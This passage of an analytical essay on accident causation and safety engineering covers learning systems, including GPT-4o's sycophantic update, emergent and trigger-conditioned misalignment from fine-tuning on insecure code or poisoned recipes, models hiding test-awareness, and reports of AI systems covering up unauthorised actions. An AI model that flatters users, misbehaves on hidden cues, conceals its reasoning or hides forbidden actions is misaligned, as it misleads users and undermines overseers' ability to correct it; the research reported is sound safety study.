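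Hollnagel is more persuasive when he questions the idea that something must have gone wrong. People often do the same things when work goes well as when it ends in an accident. The Tempe operator's inattention on the previous lap, for example, did no harm. Safety-II rests on the assumption, in Hollnagel's words, that bad outcomes are "due to usual actions under unusual circumstances". But that is a causal explanation, and it fits Mackie's account well. The usual action is one of a set of conditions that are sufficient for an accident only together with the unusual circumstances.

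Hollnagel also objected on practical grounds that the search for causes encourages prosecutors to pursue people for doing their normal work. He accepted that holding people responsible may be reasonable for society, but thought it did little for safety and could harm it by making people reluctant to report what they had done. His objection is a reason to be careful about what investigators do with causes, and it would apply even if every cause they found was real.

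### Leveson's reply

Hollnagel wrote in his 2014 book on Safety-I and Safety-II that the causes of emergent outcomes are "elusive rather than real". Leveson (2020) answered in *Safety III* that a cause can be both elusive and real.

To explain emergence, Leveson compares an aircraft's weight with gridlock on a road. Engineers can find the weight by adding up the weights of the parts. They cannot do the same for gridlock, which depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel and whether earlier jams have led some of them to leave at another time. Leveson can still explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour. An emergent property has an explanation, but the explanation has to include interactions, including feedback loops such as the effect of yesterday's jam on today's traffic.

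Her accident example is an airliner that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software was designed to block reverse thrust in the air, and on a wet runway in gusty wind it took several seconds to detect that the aircraft had landed. The software worked as its designers had specified. Investigators found that the cause lay in how the specification, the weather and the landing combined.

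Hollnagel had also written that in "a growing number of cases" people must stop assuming that they can find the cause. Leveson asked for one example. In 40 years she had never seen a properly investigated accident that known processes could not explain, apart from old cases such as boilers that exploded before anybody understood thermodynamics. The closest she came was Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Investigators do not know which of several plausible explanations is right, because it is hard to choose between them without the wreckage, but this does not suggest that the disappearance had no cause.

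This is a good answer to Hollnagel, because he made the claim and should have supported it. It is weaker evidence that investigators usually find the right causes, because they nearly always produce some explanation, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. We can be more confident in an explanation when someone has tested it by changing the supposed cause, as Chapanis did when he put a rubber wheel on the landing-gear switch.

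Leveson also calls the causality credo a straw man, because no engineer she knows believes that people can prevent every accident. But she admits that "zero accidents" is a common goal in workplace safety, so Hollnagel did not invent the idea. She claims only that engineers can identify many causes in advance and remove or control many of them, which prevents many accidents but not all. Hollnagel's criticisms of the credo hardly weaken this claim.

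### Designed systems and natural ones

Leveson suspects that her opponents are using complexity theory where they should use systems theory. Complexity theory, which is closely linked to the Santa Fe Institute, describes systems whose parts organise themselves without a designer. She thinks it suits natural systems such as the weather, and some social ones such as communities. Systems theory is older, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Norbert Wiener helped to found it. She thinks it suits systems that people have designed, such as a company's management structure or the regulation of aviation, because the design is known and people control changes to it. Both theories deal with emergence, feedback and adaptation, but in systems theory all systems have emergent behaviour, while in complexity theory, as she describes it, only systems classed as complex or chaotic do.

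The distinction helps to show how much investigators can learn from drawings and procedures, but not whether an accident has causes. A storm is a natural system, and meteorologists can often explain one that they could not have forecast a month earlier. Most sociotechnical systems also have both designed and natural parts. AWACS crews worked with designed equipment and procedures, but they also developed their own habit of leaving helicopters with the controller who handled flights on their way to the zone. Leveson and colleagues think this habit probably developed because it saved work. Her argument also assumes that engineers understand the parts they build, which is less likely to be true of a trained model.

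Part of this disagreement is about how much designers can anticipate. According to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson believes that if safety depends on people adapting, the engineers have not controlled the hazards properly. Many people in resilience engineering, the school Hollnagel belongs to, think that every design is incomplete and that people will always have to fill the gaps. Both views assume that what people do affects whether an accident happens.

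*Rule-6 tames complexity* (Cooper, 2024), by the independent safety researcher Dominic Cooper, later used the distinction between complicated and complex systems against Dekker and colleagues. Cooper took six characteristics of a complex system from the physicist Michel Baranger and could not think of any management or production system inside an organisation that had all six. He concluded that organisations are merely complicated and that accidents in them are predictable, and he compared the opposite view to "learned helplessness". This is hard to accept because he illustrates the six characteristics with examples from industry, including the conflict between production and safety. Even if organisations are merely complicated, they can still surprise people. Cooper seems to think that if accidents have causes, people can predict them. Dekker and colleagues come close to the reverse mistake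 when they treat the failure to predict accidents as a reason to stop looking for their causes.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) has since applied her approach to healthcare, which she describes as a "complex, adaptive" system. In one case, a patient did not receive a necessary medication before surgery. The nurse had never needed to give this medication before similar operations, and nobody had told her that a new procedure required it. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover the medication, the electronic record did not show who was responsible for it, and everyone thought somebody else was giving it. A traditional analysis would still name the nurse's omission as the root cause. This was the third such incident, and the first that investigators analysed with Leveson's methods.

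The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Leveson writes that there is "no such thing as a root cause" and that feedback can make causation circular. Dekker's other 2011 paper presents emergence as a different conception of cause, which is a much milder position than saying there are no causes.

### Five claims that need separate arguments

Critics of causal explanation switch between at least five claims: that an accident has no cause, that it has no single cause, that nobody could have predicted it, that nobody can know its causes, and that no account of it is uniquely correct. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

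None of the arguments shows that accidents have no causes. Dekker and colleagues describe outcomes as emerging from "a complex network of causal interactions", and one of their examples is a causal explanation that goes unusually far back. In 2000, a Singapore Airlines crew tried to take off from a closed runway in Taipei, where the lighting and signs were deficient. Dekker and colleagues connect this to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations, which left its airports outside the reach of international design rules, and they connect the exclusion to the Chinese civil war.

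The claim that accidents have no single cause is well supported. Mill made it in 1843, and Leveson accepts it. It is an argument against the NTSB's habit of ranking one "probable cause" above the rest, and against any legal or managerial process that requires a single culprit.

Dekker and colleagues are also right that many accidents are unpredictable. Simple arithmetic shows how this can be true even if every step has a cause. If we start with 0.2 and repeatedly double it, dropping whatever is in front of the decimal point, we get 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. If we start with 0.200001 instead, the difference of one millionth doubles at every step. After 10 steps the two sequences are still only about 0.001 apart, but after 18 steps the first is at 0.8 and the second at about 0.06.

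The rule is deterministic, meaning that each number completely fixes the next. But someone who can measure the starting number to only five decimal places cannot predict where the sequence will be after 18 steps. This sensitivity to initial conditions prevents such predictions but does not affect causation. Calling a system sensitive in this way is itself a causal claim, because it means that a small change at the start would make a large difference later.

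People can also foresee a type of accident without being able to predict a particular one. Six months before the shoot-down, Black Hawk pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the accident. Nobody could have predicted what would happen on April 14, but friendly fire between these aircraft was foreseeable. Dekker and colleagues say negligence law rests on Newtonian foreseeability, but the definition they quote refers only to what people can "reasonably" foresee as "likely". Their argument is a good defence for somebody who did not anticipate a freak combination of events, but a poor one for somebody who ignored repeated warnings.

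Investigators can know some causes of an accident better than others. Nobody has fully explained why the F-15's equipment briefly recognised the helicopters as friendly and then stopped. The pilots' reasons are also uncertain, because they faced possible charges of negligent homicide and their explanations changed within a week. It is much clearer who received the flight plans. Dekker and colleagues are right that the system changes after an accident, but investigators do not need to restore its earlier state if they have records of it. Uber's vehicle in Tempe kept very detailed records. Informal influences on people leave fewer records, so investigators will usually know more about the equipment than about why people acted as they did.

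Cilliers's point about omissions means that no account can be complete, and it is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of what a remedy will do. But an incomplete account can still be correct. An investigator can leave out nearly everything about the military operation in Iraq and still be right that the F-15 pilots had no flight plans for the helicopters.

Several accounts of an accident can all be correct if they answer different questions, as a prosecutor's and a brake engineer's might. But if two accounts contradict each other about what happened, at least one is wrong. Snook thought that a broken computer terminal helped explain why the controller for the no-fly zone did not take over the helicopters, because the fault interfered with communication between him and his colleague. Leveson and colleagues replied that controllers normally did not hand helicopters over even when they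 sat in their usual places next to each other. Collecting several accounts is a good way to discover such a conflict, but the investigator then has to work out who is right, because the Air Force needs to know whether to repair the terminals or change the handover procedure.

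## What changes when a component learns from data?

Leveson's case for finding causes depends partly on engineers knowing how their systems work. When the airliner ran off the runway in Warsaw, investigators could check its software's behavior against a written specification, and they found that the software had followed it. Investigators cannot make this comparison for a learning component, because engineers train it on examples instead of writing down what it should do in each case.

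### A part with nothing to fail against

A pressure valve has failed if it stays shut at the opening pressure listed on its data sheet. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent data sheet. Engineers train it on a large number of labelled images, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until most of its answers match the labels. A full specification would list the right answer for every image the camera could produce, and engineers who could write that list would not need to train a detector. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers such a specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications.

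Burton, a safety engineer, replaces the specification with a contract. The system has to meet certain guarantees whenever its inputs satisfy certain assumptions:

for every input i, if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. The assumptions A might be that the camera is clean and that it isn't snowing. The guarantees G might be that the system detects anybody within 50 metres who is at least half visible. Choosing the guarantees takes some work, because "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of the person a parked car may hide, or how many wrong answers in a row the system can give before the vehicle does something unsafe.

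Engineers cannot prove that the contract holds for every input, because there are far too many inputs to check. They can aim for a weaker condition:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest probability people will tolerate of the system meeting its guarantees. Engineers can only estimate the actual probability, because it depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, and nobody knows this exactly for a city street. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night, and AC is 99.8 percent. If 1 percent of the pedestrians are encountered at night, the detector misses about 0.15 percent overall and passes. If the owner starts running the vehicles later into the evening, so that 10 percent are encountered at night, the same detector misses about 0.59 percent and fails.

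Measuring rare failures also requires very large tests. An engineer who wants to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million needs about three million independent trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. Burton therefore wants developers to combine overall failure rates with other evidence, such as targeted tests of particular weaknesses.

When a component learns from data, it is harder to say which part failed. Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 99.8 percent of pedestrians. It finds 99.9 percent, and the vehicle kills someone the detector missed. The output was wrong, yet the detector met its requirement. Valves have tolerated failure rates too, but a stuck valve also departs from its own design, so an engineer can call it broken without knowing anything about other valves. Some guarantees for a learned component apply only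 to groups of outputs, so no single wrong output can violate them. In one of Burton's examples, about 80 percent of the detections a model makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

### From training data to an accident

Burton keeps the idea of a causal path but puts an "insufficiency" where older models put a broken part. The path has five steps:

1. The training data or the model's architecture has a limitation, such as too few images taken at night.
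2. The limitation leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, a weakness that may go unnoticed.
3. A triggering condition, meaning an input or situation that exposes the weakness, occurs.
4. The model produces an erroneous output.
5. The software that processes the output fails to catch or compensate for the error, and the system can then do something unsafe.

The standard ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards of this kind, in which nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. In Mackie's terms, the insufficiency, the trigger and the failure to catch the error are together enough for the unsafe action, but none is enough alone. Burton sorts remedies by the step of the path they act on. Developers can work on the first two steps during design, for example by collecting more images, and can add plausibility checks that act on the last step while the system is running.

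In Tempe, the evidence for the later steps is much better than for the earlier ones. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk, and the erroneous outputs were the labels that kept changing. The tracking software could have compensated for them, but its rule about discarding an object's history made their effects worse. The NTSB did not trace the labels to any gap in training data. An investigator who gives "insufficient training data" as the cause of such a crash is guessing unless somebody has checked.

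Attributing an error to an "insufficiency" explains nothing if the error is the only evidence of that insufficiency. The explanation becomes informative when it also covers other cases. If the detector mislabels other people pushing bicycles at night, but not by day, engineers have found a real weakness. They can then test whether a lack of night images in the training data caused it by adding such images, retraining the model and measuring whether the errors become rarer.

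### Machines with a history

Burton's model assumes that training finishes before the component is used. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, drew a distinction in *Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception* (1972) that helps explain why this matters. He called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that past operations have changed, so its response to the same input can vary. A lamp with a single push button is a simple example, because pressing the button turns the lamp on or off depending on what the last press did.

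In symbols, a trivial machine computes y = f(x), where x is the input and y is the output. A non-trivial machine also has a state z, and each input does two things:

y = f(x, z) and next z = g(x, z)

Von Foerster emphasised that such a machine is still deterministic. Anyone who opened it could read its rules, but working them out from outside is hard. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are only 4⁴ = 256 trivial machines. If the machine also has four internal states, its rules form a table with 16 entries, each giving one of four outputs and one of four next states, so there are 16¹⁶ possible tables. Checking a billion of these every second would take nearly 600 years.

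Learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a non-trivial machine. Uber's tracking software was non-trivial because engineers had chosen a rule that made its prediction for an object depend on how the system had classified that object before. A trained classifier with fixed weights is trivial if it processes each image separately. A chatbot with fixed weights is also trivial in this sense if the whole conversation counts as the input, although most chatbots select words partly at random. If only the latest message counts as the input, the earlier conversation is part of the internal state. Some chatbots also store information from earlier conversations, and developers retrain them on what users liked, so over a longer period the state includes users' past behaviour.

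If investigators repeat an input after an accident and the error does not recur, the test proves nothing unless the component is in the same state as it was during the accident. Investigators therefore need the weights, the conversation and any stored memory from that time. Developers can save exact copies of all three, which is not possible with an air traffic controller's memory.

### Several improvements and one bad update

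Training can also make a component respond badly to inputs that nobody was trying to affect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For this update, engineers tested adjustments separately and then combined them, including changes related to user feedback, memory and fresher data. One adjustment added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

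Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 points on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The total score is a weighted average of the two scores, and each of two changes moves a tenth of the weight from the main signal to user feedback.

| Changes made | Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
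|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Either one | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

When an engineer tests either change alone, the candid reply scores higher, but with both changes training favours the flattering one. No part has failed, because each signal scores the replies as its designers intended. Both changes are still causes by the but-for test, since undoing either one would restore the candid reply. The scores are linear in the weights, and the result is surprising because training rewards whichever reply scores higher.

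OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28, three days after completing its release. Returning to the earlier model is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show which of the update's changes were responsible. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train versions without some of the changes. Testing every combination would take eight training runs for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI reports no such experiment and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

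OpenAI's review before release had a related weakness. It included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI relied heavily on its trial with users. But the model had been trained partly to win users' approval, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The trial therefore could not independently check the training.

### Insecure code and bad advice

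In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this side effect emergent misalignment.

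They compared it with two other versions, neither of which showed the effect. One had learned from secure code, and the other from insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second comparison suggested that the insecure code itself mattered less than what it implied about the assistant that wrote it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers ask and which model they train. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 percent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1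 completed this sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

A model counted as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the version trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. These two were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three more models showed it in only one run, although the two runs differed only in their random seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after training on insecure code in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if larger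 models are more prone to the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

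That conclusion depends on tests being able to find the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that ordinary tests can miss it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25 percent when they told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

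Further training did not reliably remove the problem. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversations, models could still misbehave when a question contained cues related to code. The educational version had looked safe in the original experiment, but with a later model, GPT-4.1, it too was misaligned when the questions resembled its training prompts. Stopping training early was not reliable either. Schreiber and Goldstein found that under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one.

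Two models with the same overall misalignment rate can also be misaligned in entirely different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models trained on thirteen datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that results for the educational version vary as well, and in its own experiments neither the educational nor the insecure version consistently produces more misalignment. The claim about what the code implies is therefore less certain than it looked in 2025.

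These experiments undermine modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Engineers rely on it when they repair a brake without retesting the radio. In a language model, answers about code and answers about boredom come from largely the same weights, so a change to one can affect the other. But the experiments are also unusually good evidence about causes, because researchers trained the same model twice, changed only the code in the examples, and compared the results. Accident investigators cannot rerun the evening in Tempe with one thing changed. The causal claim the experiments support is conditional, much like Mackie's claim about sweets and tooth decay. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned if the model is large enough, the training goes on long enough and, in some cases, the question contains the right cue.

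### Do engineers know how these parts work?

We can show that training a model on insecure code causes misalignment without knowing how it does so inside the model. Interpretability researchers study how by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. If they could fully explain those numbers, Leveson's premise that engineers understand the parts of their systems would hold for trained models too.

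For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to do this by breaking models into understandable components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour in present-day models and to catch it as it happens. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind.

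Both teams still try to find causes. Lindsey reports a growing need for root-cause analysis, because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful here, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

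One newer tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried some of the activation's information. They used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations, so a description could be convincing but wrong. The researchers therefore also checked their findings with other methods.

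Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding the components themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles", his unit of counting, have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the exact numbers depend on the researcher's choice of thresholds.

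Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of those they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked the model questions might not notice the difference.

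Even if Cammarata is right, engineers could know what each neuron does and still not know what the model will do. Leveson's example of gridlock also applies inside the model, since someone can understand every car and still be surprised by the jam. Her premise is therefore false of trained models if it means that engineers can fully explain how a part produces its behaviour. They can explain some behaviours, and they are getting better at it.

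Leveson's approach may not need the premise in this strong form. She regularly includes pilots in her analyses, although nobody can fully explain how a pilot's brain produces a decision. She needs a reasonable idea of what the pilot might do and of what would keep the aircraft safe if the pilot did the wrong thing. Investigators have a century of experience with pilots' mistakes but much less with trained models. A developer can also replace every copy of a model overnight with a version that has different weaknesses.

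### The case that AI is not so new

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think that people make far too much of these differences. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines, so a good score for one component, such as a high AUC on a test set, cannot establish that the system is safe, whether or not the component learned from data.

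They also doubt that strange behaviour is peculiar to AI. During one space shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. Nobody took this to mean that circuits can't be understood. In 2024, badly formatted updates to a widely used security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. They see unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system as just a kind of surprise, and argue that the belief that machine learning is unique has given developers an excuse to stop writing down requirements.

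The healthcare example from Kroll and colleagues supports their argument well. Developers trained a model to identify the patients who most needed extra care, using healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill people were. Because of structural inequalities, healthcare spending in the United States is lower for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. An auditor can explain this harm without examining the model's weights, because the developers gave the model the wrong objective, a kind of mistake engineers were making long before machine learning. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers were actively worried about bias and still did not see that their proxy would produce it.

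The same is true of much of the GPT-4o case. Kroll and colleagues recommend learning from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its practitioners agree in advance how much downtime they will accept and can delay new features once a service has used up that allowance. This makes it harder for managers eager to launch to ignore a warning. OpenAI adopted something similar after the rollback, when it committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if the user trial looked good.

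Their argument is weaker against emergent misalignment. Ordinary software also has side effects, but when an update to a payroll program breaks the invoices, a programmer can usually find the line of code or the shared file that connects them. Kroll and colleagues value this kind of traceability highly. Developers can trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour to a dataset and a training run, but often no further. They can still manage the risk by testing more widely and keeping the old version ready, but they will find it harder to predict which tests they need, since few people would think of asking a recipe model about fishing trips.

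Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which looks for the controls that should have kept a system safe. They ask, but do not answer, whether its tools need changing for systems that developers specify "inductively rather than procedurally", meaning by examples instead of instructions. They also worry that translating social and ethical harms into engineering terms could leave out much of what matters to the people affected, and that a very detailed analysis might persuade an organisation that a system is safe merely because it passed.

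The first of these doubts is serious because they define a safe system as one that avoids losses in every state its designers foresaw. They distinguish this from managing a risk, which means keeping it below some tolerable level. Burton's contract also has to hold for every input, and he concluded that engineers can only estimate how often a learned part will meet it. If they and Burton are both right, a system with a learned part can be safe only if something else prevents the loss when that part is wrong.

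Sometimes a simple change elsewhere in the system can compensate for a learned component's errors. After Uber changed its tracking software to keep an object's history, the vehicle could detect that something was moving into its lane even if the classifier could not reliably identify it as a bicycle. A chatbot that flatters people has no equally simple check, because software that recognises flattery would probably have to learn from examples too.

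## How does a control model replace the chain of events?

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), every component, learned or not, needs something else to keep its behaviour safe. An investigator using STAMP looks for the people, rules and machines that should have kept the system within safe limits, and tries to explain why they did not.

### Safety as a control problem

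One day, drivers could not get their rental cars off the ferries that connect the islands of coastal Washington State. A rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries had moved the cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this in *STPA Handbook* as an example of a loss in which no component failed, since both the device and the ferries worked as intended.

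In STAMP, the problem is a missing constraint, a limit on how the system may behave. The missing constraint here might have been that cars must be able to leave a ferry under their own power. The rental company controlled the device and the ferry operator controlled the boats, but apparently nobody was responsible for how the two worked together.

Anything that enforces constraints is a controller. It influences a process through control actions, such as a command to brake, and receives feedback, such as a reading of wheel speed. It also needs a control algorithm, which determines its actions, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the process. In a person, the process model consists of beliefs, and in ordinary software it consists of stored values. According to Leveson, accidents in complex systems often happen because the process model does not match the actual process.

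The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when very sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded in the air. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's workload. The engines probably stopped about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes this kind of crash as a combination of an unsafe command (engines off while the spacecraft is in the air), a wrong process model (the spacecraft is on the ground) and misleading feedback (a touchdown signal in the air).

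Most systems have several controllers, arranged by authority in a control structure. Air traffic controllers instruct the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. Each level sends commands to the one below and receives feedback from it. Controllers lower in the structure don't always have to obey those above them. Pilots, for example, may disregard an instruction that would endanger the flight. Regulators, courts, insurers and managers are controllers too, and a company's culture can enforce a constraint just as a valve can.

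A decision high in the structure can weaken many safeguards at once. In 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had a vent scrubber, a flare tower, a refrigeration unit and alarms. Under severe pressure to cut costs, the company had halved the number of maintenance and operating staff and turned off the refrigeration unit. The scrubber and flare tower were out of operation because nobody had maintained them. Leveson points out that multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities would have made an accident seem practically impossible.

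### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on STAMP for finding hazards before an accident happens. Leveson and Thomas explain it with an airliner's wheel brakes, which the crew can apply themselves or leave to a computer.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will cause a loss under some worst-case conditions outside the system. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but a wind blowing towards the city is not, because engineers cannot control the wind. For the airliner, one hazard is slowing down too little after landing. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so the airliner must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time.

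In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure and assigns each controller its responsibilities. These determine what the controller's process model must contain, and therefore what feedback it needs. The brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback on wheel speeds. Drawing the structure can be enough to reveal a problem, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

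The third step is to find unsafe control actions. These come in four kinds:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The computer does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed automatic braking |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The computer brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer starts braking too long after touchdown |
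| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry has to state the context, because braking is safe after landing and dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but an analyst can consider all four and still overlook the situation that matters.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The controller might break down, follow a bad algorithm, receive an unsafe command from another controller or have a wrong process model. For example, the wheel-speed reading may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The computer then registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The analyst also looks for correct commands that never take effect, for example because of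 a wiring error. New analysts can get stuck at this step, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a more formal procedure, which should also help reviewers find missing scenarios.

### The Tempe crash as a control problem

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for past accidents. The analyst draws the control structure as it was at the time, finds the constraints it failed to enforce, and examines why each controller acted as it did. When the controller is a person, the analyst works out what made sense to them in the circumstances. Dobbe (2022) notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that hindsight tends to draw attention away from this and towards what the operator did wrong.

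In Tempe, the constraint was that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from people in or entering its path. Uber's software controlled the SUV's steering and brakes, using its sensors as feedback. The operator supervised the software and could take over at any time, relying on her view of the road, a tablet and any alerts. Volvo's emergency braking could also have controlled the brakes, but it was off. Uber's engineers determined how the software behaved, and Uber's supervisors set the operators' rules and could check on the operators using the inward-facing video. Arizona and the federal regulator were the controllers above Uber, but neither required a safety plan, so they had little feedback about how Uber ran its tests.

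The software's failure to brake while the woman was walking towards its lane was an unsafe control action of the first kind. Its process model wrongly represented her at different moments as a stationary object or as a vehicle travelling along the next lane. The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software misinterpreted their readings because it dropped her tracking history each time it reclassified her.

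When the software did register an emergency, it withheld hard braking for a second, so the command came too late. By then, the software represented the road correctly, but engineers had designed it on the faulty assumption that the operator might take over during that second. The software could not check this because the vehicle did not monitor the operator's alertness, as Stanton (2019) observed in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*.

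The operator also failed to brake. She probably thought the road was clear or the vehicle would handle any obstacle, as it had on earlier trips. This is an inference, and she told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet. But it suggests that each controller was relying on the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that this problem can arise whenever two controllers share a process.

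A false belief is harder to find at the company level. Uber put a single operator in each vehicle and rarely checked the video, but its managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so they cannot have believed that all operators followed it. Their process model may have been fairly accurate. In STAMP's terms, the flaw would then be in the control algorithm, meaning how they made decisions with the information they had.

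Stanton, a human factors engineer, carried out his own CAST analysis for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation. He found failures at every level. There were no international standards for safe vehicle automation, no regulations for testing it and no adequate safeguard against operators using their phones. The sign telling people not to cross at the median was small and unlit. He concluded that the failures were mainly in control rather than feedback.

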